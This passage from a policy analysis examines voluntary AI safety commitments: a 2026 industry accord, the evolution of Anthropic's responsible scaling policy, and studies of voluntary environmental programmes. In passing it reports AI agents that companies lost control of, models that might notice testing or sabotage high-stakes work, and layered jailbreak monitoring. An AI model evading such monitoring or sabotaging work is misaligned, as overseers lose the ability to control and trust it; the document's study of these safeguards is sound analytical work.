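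Even the promise is slightly uncertain, because the signatories wrote that they "believe each company should" put the four layers in place. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* says government lawyers would immediately strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such a statement false. The author, who worked on binding agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment, finds a firm "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

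That reading is a little too harsh. Near the end of the accord, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which most people would call a promise. The author's other criticisms are stronger. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The signed accord set no date that outsiders could check and gave nobody the power to enforce it.

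### How much the accord added

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to in the accord, in some form, or had promised it before. In Seoul, for instance, companies had promised to assess risks throughout a model's life and to assign staff and resources to the work. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024.

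The accord's most substantial addition is the external auditor. In 2023 companies promised outside red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws in a model. The auditor is supposed to assess the company's own controls, including its monitoring during training, which is closer to what Apollo Research and the signatories of the evaluators' letter want. This requirement added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because Amodei and Altman had already promised employee-level access. It could matter more at Nvidia and xAI, which are not among the companies where METR has piloted its risk assessments.

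The accord requires the companies only to partner with an auditor or evaluator. Sanger says they committed to embedding outside experts who can blow the whistle, but that was in Amodei's essay of 12 September.

In other respects the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, with nothing on watermarks, rewards for people who report flaws, or research on social harms. More importantly, none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditors report to a committee of the board, so if the company keeps their findings private, nobody could repeat Wang and colleagues' exercise in 2028. Advocates who see public evidence as the main benefit of outside evaluation got very little from the accord.

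A board committee may not be much of a check either. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so directors who disagree with him about a model can object or resign but would struggle to overrule him.

Supporters think this criticism ignores the alternative. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told his followers that adopting internal controls and external audits now was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. National Law Review adds that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, whereas the idea that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls is well established in finance and other industries.

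Sanger argues that the early-warning systems companies have built since 2023 clearly failed, by the companies' own accounts, because they discovered nearly all the misbehaving agents after the fact. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" when such incidents would only become more serious. The incidents show that companies can sign three rounds of safety promises and still lose control of their agents, but not that the promises were useless, since there might have been more incidents without them.

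### The dates set in December

The government began to follow up in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Trump's new AI task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with three others. He also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late incident reports or inadequate fixes, and it planned a system for companies to give early warning. According to a White House account of the meeting, the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

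On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. The White House's wording, as given in CNA (2026), is firmer for some steps than for others.

| Step | Date | What the companies said |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Agreed |
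| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Committed |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" to |

Companies have promised to hire an auditor by New Year, but having the board committee meet by the end of January is only a target. The committee is supposed to receive everyone else's findings and make sure that the company acts on them, so the softest wording applies to the part of the system that the other parts depend on.

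Some news reports blurred this difference. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) describes all the dates as firm deadlines and says the committees "must" meet. It also reports a further task for 31 December, drafting roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September, but they mostly test whether something exists, whatever its quality. "Minimum internal standards" could be demanding or almost empty, because each company can apparently write its own. A company would meet the deadline whether it gave an auditor a month's access and no right to publish or gave a team employee-level access. OpenAI and Anthropic already had outside assessors at work, so the December deadline is a bigger test for the other four companies. Outsiders can judge the result only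 if those four name their auditors and describe the terms.

The task force could ask for that information, but it cannot penalize a company that refuses. When it adopted its charter on 15 October, it gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline, so officials should be able to find out which companies met the deadlines before deciding whether voluntary promises are enough.

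## What responsible scaling policies changed inside AI companies

Anyone could check which companies had published a safety framework by the time the Paris summit opened, but finding out whether a framework changed what a company's staff did is much harder. Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which adopted the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has since published its own view of what worked.

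Karnofsky is the main source. He helped develop the idea, began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined the staff in January 2025 and led the rewrite published in February 2026. His wife is one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, and NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts each co-founder's stake in the company at more than $20 billion. He is hardly neutral, but he knows things that no outsider does, and some of what he says embarrasses both him and Anthropic.

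### The design of 2023

Karnofsky and METR worked out the basic design of responsible scaling policies together. A developer picks a dangerous capability, decides which safeguards a model with that capability would need, and tests its models as they improve. If a model is about to reach that capability and the safeguards aren't ready, the developer pauses until they are.

Karnofsky gives three goals for such policies. One was to create a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. A company that has called a model unsafe without a certain safeguard will be embarrassed if the model is ready before the safeguard. Another goal was to try out safeguards that laws might later require. The third was to help companies and governments reach a shared understanding of the risks by tying tests to specific dangers. He says a long voluntary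 pause was never a core goal, though many people assumed it was and criticised the idea as unrealistic.

METR also suggested an escape clause, which lets a company relax a commitment under stated conditions, because it worried that cautious companies would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. A developer could keep going if it believed that its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

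Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it better understood what more capable models would need.

### One if-then commitment, step by step

The commitment on chemical and biological weapons is the clearest example of the if-then design in use. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the "if" is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The "then" was ASL-3, which combined a deployment standard against misuse with a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

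Anthropic (2026) keeps a page of policy updates, where it published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. The deployment plan had four layers:

1. Access controls would give some trusted users, such as safety testers, different safeguards from everyone else.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to spot dangerous content, would read requests and answers in real time and block some of them.
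3. A slower monitoring system would use a cheap model to scan conversations and a stronger one to examine anything suspicious.
4. Staff would follow a set procedure for quickly fixing any new way around these defences.

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having shown that its model was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, the company applied them as a precaution because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, he said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic explains that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that passing isn't strong evidence of danger. Laboratory studies could provide stronger evidence, but they take so long that better models are available before the results are in.

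Anthropic found a wide zone in which it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. The policies' designers hadn't expected this. Karnofsky had imagined a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to avoid causing much danger, and late enough for them to persuade governments to act. Anthropic could be cautious about ASL-3 because the safeguards weren't too burdensome, but the ambiguity gave it a weak case for asking anyone else to act. By Anthropic's own account, shared understanding has therefore been the least successful of the three original goals.

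### What it took to resist jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak on a narrow set of dangerous topics than they would have been without something very much like the policy. He says researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the company's main defence against jailbreaks, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist them.

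Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Karnofsky lists what else had to happen, much of it in teams with different managers and priorities:

- Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers.
- They had to make those systems run smoothly and cheaply without weakening the classifiers.
- They had to update the systems whenever the classifiers changed.
- Staff had to deal with customers who complained when a classifier blocked a harmless request.
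- Somebody had to decide which customers deserved an exemption.
- Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers and follow the same rules.

Any of these teams could have made the company miss the goal by treating it as another team's responsibility. Karnofsky thinks the policy prevented this by making it common knowledge that the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer tracked decisions across the company that might affect the goal and met regularly with people in many departments. Karnofsky reported to this officer and advised teams on what the policy required.

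Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it had met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that writing it showed the company where its defences were weakest. Since then, he has often heard colleagues respond to a proposed safeguard change or exemption by pointing out that they would have to explain it in the next update. His account of how a public document can influence daily decisions is specific and believable, but it is one employee's recollection.

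The published record partly supports him. Anthropic described classifiers, access controls and monitoring as its plan for ASL-3 seven months before activating it, so it didn't invent the connection afterwards. But the record can't show what Anthropic would have done without a policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. Those companies may have been following its example, or any company with such capable models might have wanted these classifiers.

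Karnofsky is also fairly unsure whether the result justified the effort. Helping novices make weapons isn't among the worst dangers he worries about, and he wonders whether moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many topics would be better than strong resistance on a few.

### Mixed results on security

Karnofsky also credits the policy with a concerted effort on security, but he is less sure it was the right one. Anthropic hired and built up its security teams more aggressively, which he considers good. It also put a lot of work into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its network, so that a thief would struggle to copy a model's enormous weight files. He thinks that was a reasonable bet but worries that it took effort away from many small, dull improvements.

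Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically sophisticated employee with permission to use the weights be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such employees, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without the egress controls.

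On 14 May 2025, the same month it switched on ASL-3, Anthropic clarified which insiders the ASL-3 security standard did not cover. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic's reason was that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is sensible, but the timing naturally attracts suspicion because Anthropic clarified the standard just as it had to meet it.

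After the first year of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced teams to spend time on frequent testing that they could have spent on improving the tests.

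### Thresholds that were too costly to declare

The next thresholds, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons or could dramatically accelerate AI progress, were much more demanding. People generally understood that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers. In early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless the company paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar.

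Karnofsky says this put enormous pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff found that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the company would have had to slow down or stop on its own, with little visible benefit to the public. It was much more convenient to find that the model lacked the capability, or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky felt this pressure himself, but he doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call.

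The problem is easier to see with some made-up numbers. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that a model has crossed a threshold, that a safeguard would prevent harm $H$ if it has, and that the safeguard costs $C$. Somebody weighing costs against benefits would apply the safeguard if

$$p \ge \frac{C}{H}$$

If $H$ is 100, a 5% chance is enough to justify classifiers that cost 5, but a pause that costs 80 requires an 80% chance. A company that thinks the chance is 30% would install the classifiers but not pause. An if-then commitment should prevent this calculation by fixing the response in advance. But staff still have to decide whether the condition has been met, and the cost of the response can influence that decision when the evidence is ambiguous.

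Anthropic's own statements suggest that the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automated research, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised with an earlier release, and two weeks later it replaced the threshold.

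Karnofsky had been pushing for Anthropic to change its rules since February 2025, so the change wasn't a last-minute reaction to one model. But he pushed for it partly because he could see burdensome thresholds coming, so a cynic could say that Anthropic changed the rules just before they became difficult to follow. His testimony about the pressure is more credible because it embarrasses his employer, though it isn't quite an admission against his own interest, since it is also the main argument for the rewrite he led.

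### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its biggest change was that Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI blog post giving Williams and Freund's own views, explains what else changed. Anthropic stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead and dropped its promise to make an affirmative case, at the lower research threshold, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

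Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both lists in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
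| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
| Misaligned AI that could sabotage high-stakes work | Describe capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
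| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Research stronger security, log and analyse all critical AI development, assess alignment, improve internal testing and get external review | Make a strong argument that covers top-tier states, the company's own staff up to its chief executive, and the AI itself |

Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows anyway but can't guarantee it. In the other two rows, the recommendation goes well beyond the plan. If Anthropic is right about what safety requires, it could carry out its whole plan for automated research and still leave the risk too high.

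The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

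Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival. Suppose two competitors are three months behind Anthropic, and only one of them is careful. Anthropic would have no clear lead and no evidence that everyone is being safe, so it would have no duty to delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei has written that frontier developers in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, so this situation looks like the normal one. Karnofsky himself thinks these promises have little upside or downside as written.

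### Public goals and regular reports

To replace the pressure its old commitments created, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. Karnofsky says staff chose the goals by asking who would have to do the work, whether those people thought it was possible, and when the company might regret having promised it. He hopes that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews will be enough to get the work done, but says it's an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

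The first results are encouraging, though Anthropic assesses its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding more serious jailbreaks with its own methods than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison between an automated system and the bounties the company had run since April. Another goal, launching "moonshot" projects on information security, was much easier. Anthropic had launched them by 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, and then set more detailed goals for the projects.

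Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In it, the company must estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. The company must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total danger because rivals have similar models. If that comparison with rivals is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust is an outside body that can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors.

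The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims, two of which it breaks into smaller ones, to argue that the risk is low. Readers who disagree can at least see which claim to dispute. The chapter also covers unreleased models, lists ways the argument might be wrong, such as models noticing that they are being tested, and includes a review by Claude.

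Anthropic must get outside review if the trust requests it, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Karnofsky would ideally have set that threshold somewhat lower. He explains that the company wanted to practise outside review before it became compulsory, because it was high-stakes and experimental. METR reviewed the August report before Anthropic had declared the threshold passed.

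### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified how it would recognise dramatic acceleration in AI research and stated that it could still pause in circumstances the policy didn't cover. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. NPR points out that all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust, which makes it a weaker check than it first appears. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for new types of biological and chemical weapons.

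Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still the latest in early November. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version of a report, but it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It must show the complete report to at least 200 employees (about 4% of the 5,300 it had by November) and give the others a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information about risk had become too sensitive to share so widely.

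Anthropic also changed the research threshold again. It counts progress as having doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. For example, if gains in computing power and efficiency together used to give AI developers a 9-fold improvement each year, doubled progress would mean a $9^2 = 81$-fold improvement. Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI only keeps overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself, and steady progress might just stay steady. The change makes sense for that purpose, but it means AI could be doing much of the research before Anthropic has to declare that the threshold has been met.

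### Had the pause always been conditional?

Karnofsky says Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Williams and Freund also write that the pause commitment had always been conditional. The successive versions of the policy only partly support these claims.

| Version | Promise | When Anthropic could relax it |
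|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause if safeguards weren't ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Don't train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onwards (February 2026) | Delay only in the two situations that depend on rivals | When Anthropic no longer believed it had a significant lead, or once it had matched careful rivals |

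For the first 13 months, the exception was so narrow that an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have justified using it, so Karnofsky's "always" is wrong about version 1.0. His description fits METR's original proposal better than the policy Anthropic first adopted. It also fits version 2.0, in which Anthropic broadened the exception considerably and said that if it used the exception, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

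Most readers would still have missed the exception, which Williams and Freund say was in a footnote. The first sentence of both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

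Anthropic rewrote the policy rather than use the exception, and said that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue, had not yet arisen. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also expected that nobody would be alarmed when the company used the exception, and that rivals would then learn they could drop their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

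### The dispute over the rewrite

Karnofsky's wider defence is that a rigid commitment is only as good as the prediction behind it. If the prediction is wrong, staff work on the wrong problems and assess risks under pressure. He also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would frighten anyone into acting, and thinks that at present it would make the company look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He argues that a company leading the race can propose a draw more credibly than one that has dropped out.

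Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to admit the promises no longer held. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. A second post by Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own industry recommendations, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-government has largely failed.

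Karnofsky answers the objection that the policy can change at any time by noting that the main rewrite took him a year of hard work. That is a fair point about the main rewrite, but the four later revisions took less than five months in total. They were smaller, though not all were trivial.

One commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, and was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for getting governments to act. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the real problem is that no company can realistically slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei has since published principles for such legislation.

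Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They were less worried than other critics about losing the pause, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. As they see it, the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. They also value the information in the Risk Reports, especially about internal models. But they wanted more binding promises that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of safety staff, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

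Their argument shows why Anthropic shouldn't have left in place a promise it wasn't going to honour. But it doesn't answer the complaint of people who relied on that promise, which Mowshowitz is right to consider legitimate. Advocates who negotiate with a company should probably conclude from both sides that a promise to do something very expensive in a few years is weak evidence of what the company will do, however firmly it is worded.

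### The first threshold under the new rules

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the new policy's threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had said the day before that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

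If Karnofsky is right, staff should find it easier to declare a threshold when doing so won't force the company to pause. The declaration fits that prediction. But a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such things, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

In the earlier assessments, Anthropic was very close to the threshold. In August, the company had said that progress was accelerating by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 using figures in the private version of the same report. In the example above, that means multiplying by about 76 in a year, compared with a threshold of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Four days before the declaration, Ajeya Cotra disagreed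 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, and she thought Anthropic already appeared to be past the threshold.

Under version 2.2, a similar finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. Williams and Freund say the threshold in version 3.0 used Anthropic's earlier definition of its higher research threshold. Karnofsky thought the company couldn't have the safeguards for that higher threshold ready without pausing. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic has reworded the threshold since version 3.0 and based its declaration partly on future models. Under the current policy, it has to pursue the security research, record-keeping and testing in its plan, and obtain an external review if it heavily redacts a report. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications.

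On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the announcement as Freedom Bunker quotes it, he does not say that the scaling policy required the delay.

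## Estimating what a commitment changes

A promise has zero additionality if the company keeps it but would have acted the same way without it. For example, Anthropic might have delayed its training run even without a scaling policy, after a summer of incidents at its own offices and at its rivals.

A pledge adds less than it seems to if the company was already doing what it promised. The same is true, to a lesser extent, if the company would soon have done it anyway. For example, if a safeguard matters for five years and a pledge brings it forward by six months, the pledge adds only a tenth of what it seems to.

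A commitment can also draw people away from better work. Suppose a security team would have removed 3 units of risk by fixing many small weaknesses, but the company moves it to a promised safeguard that removes 4. The commitment has then removed 1 extra unit of risk. If the safeguard removed only 2, the commitment would have left the company with 1 more unit of risk than it would otherwise have had, but outsiders would see only the kept promise and not the skipped repairs. Karnofsky has a similar worry about Anthropic's limits on how fast data can leave its network.

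### Tests of additionality and their biases

An obvious test is to compare a company's conduct before and after it signs. Another is to compare companies that signed with companies that didn't. Both can be very misleading, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that signers tested 60% of their new models for dangerous abilities before a pledge and 90% after it, while non-signers went from 20% to 40%. The before-and-after test credits the pledge with 30 percentage points, and the comparison of the two groups afterwards credits it with 50. Researchers usually prefer to combine the two:

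$$\text{effect} = (90 - 60) - (40 - 20) = 10 \text{ points}$$

Even 10 may be too high, because careful companies tend to sign first. Promising to test is easy for a company that already wants to test. The calculation accounts for signers starting at a higher level, but even without signing, careful companies would probably have improved faster than careless ones. This is the most serious bias in judging AI commitments.

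The estimate can also be too low. Signers that already test most of their models have little room to improve, and non-signers may copy them. Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, point out that standard methods give wrong estimates when a programme also changes the firms outside it, for example by spreading information about cleaner technology. Matisoff (2015) notes that common statistical models may adjust for the mechanisms that make a programme work. For instance, if a commitment's main effect was to make AI companies hire more safety staff, a researcher who compared only companies with equally large safety teams would miss that effect.

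Timing can help show whether a commitment changed a company's conduct. If the conduct was steady for years and changed soon after the company signed, the commitment is a plausible cause. If the change came first, the company may have signed to get credit for it. But some companies prepare for months before announcing a commitment, so an earlier change could still result from it. Companies also tend to sign after a scandal or when a law seems likely, and either could have changed their conduct without the commitment.

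Internal documents can be much more convincing. A budget request that cites the commitment, written before any outsider had asked about it, is good evidence that the commitment influenced spending. But outsiders normally see only the documents that a company has chosen to release or an angry employee has chosen to leak.

Staff know which arguments won in meetings. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic built its jailbreak defences is useful because he lists specific tasks, so colleagues could dispute it. But people tend to credit their own work, and no employee has seen what the company would have done without its policy.

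### Chemical companies after Bhopal

Researchers have tested additionality much more thoroughly in other industries, especially for pollution. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, with ten principles and over 100 management practices.

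Every member of the association had to take part, but members chose their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, though it had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, checked whether members became cleaner. They used emissions reports that American factories must file by law, covering 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business. They then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This let them compare a small paint factory with other paint factories of its size.

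Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In two of the statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but this test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The results suggest that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, but it is unclear whether it slowed them down.

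A simple before-and-after test would have made Responsible Care look like a success. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990. But members were improving no faster than they had before, so the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned campaigners' and regulators' attention to those firms. If so, it did some good, but comparing members with non-members would make it look less effective because the non-members also improved in response to it.

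Careful companies don't always join first. Large, well-known polluters joined Responsible Care, perhaps because they most needed the protection, though King and Lenox allow that members may just have reported their emissions more honestly. In AI, careful companies have so far joined first. Anthropic wrote the first scaling policy, and the earliest signers of the White House commitments have documented the most. That could change as signing becomes routine, because companies with poor records will then have more reason to sign.

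### The argument over 33/50

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives asking them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The agency named the programme 33/50 after its goals, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both from 1988 levels. Roughly 1,300 companies joined. Companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out, and the main rewards for taking part were certificates and good publicity. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

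It is much less clear how much of this the programme caused. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so companies could take credit for cuts they had already made. Two of the chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required companies to phase them out. The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17.

Coglianese and Nash collect the conflicting results in *Motivating Without Mandates* (2016). Khanna and Damon credited participation with a 28% reduction in the first three years. Innes and Sam also found a reduction, mainly in 1991 and 1992. Vidovic and another economist named Khanna concluded in 2007 that firms had made most of their cuts before the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran found that in the chemical industry the benefit disappeared once she left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals.

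Later researchers tried to settle the matter by looking at individual facilities, since the EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its facilities took part. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) studied 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies and found that those that had individually committed did no better than those that hadn't. But a year later, Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna found that releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities, although the effect was weaker in some circumstances.

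Both results could be right. Vidovic and Khanna say that earlier work by Bi and her co-author compared participating facilities with all others, including those of companies that never joined. In that comparison, existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't can look like effects of the programme. Vidovic and Khanna avoided this problem by comparing facilities only within companies that had joined. But if a company's promise led it to clean up every factory it owned, their comparison would not show the improvement.

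The researchers had far better data than anyone has on AI companies: thousands of facilities, a numerical target and emissions reports required by law. They still disagreed after more than a decade of studies.

### Typical effects of voluntary programmes

Morgenstern and Pizer's *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, in Resources, summarises the seven case studies in a book they edited in 2007. Six of the case studies covered programmes for companies, and one covered a programme for households.

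| Programme | Incentive | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| US 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals | Publicity, and regulation that firms expected | Up to 28%, but disputed |
| Danish energy agreements | Rebate on a green tax, repayable if the company failed | 2–8% |
| British climate agreements | Part of a package with an energy tax and emissions trading | Modest |
| Japanese industry's climate plan | Threat of a tax or a cap on emissions | On target, but unclear how much was extra |
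| German cement makers' climate pledge | None at first | No faster progress than in the previous two decades |
| US Climate Wise programme | Technical advice | None detectable after two years |
| Californian advice to households on energy | Information from experts | Several per cent in at least two of three schemes |

The energy programmes all had effects below 10%, typically near 5%. Morgenstern and Pizer think effects of this size are worth having, but they find it hard to argue for voluntary programmes where people clearly want major changes. Stronger incentives mainly increased the number of companies taking part, and did surprisingly little to increase the effect on each participant.

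*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) treats a programme's total effect as depending on how many firms participate and on the average effect on each. There is often a trade-off between the two, because governments tend to attach demanding entry conditions to the best rewards. The EPA's flagship scheme for environmental leaders had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities, yet the agency's own inspectors found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector.

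Other reviews are no more encouraging. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides found, across more than 30,000 firms, that non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants. Firms with problems may have been more likely to join, as in Responsible Care, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the programmes did harm. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programmes and described earlier research on effectiveness as inconclusive, partly because most researchers had studied one programme at a time.

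### Which features went with real effects

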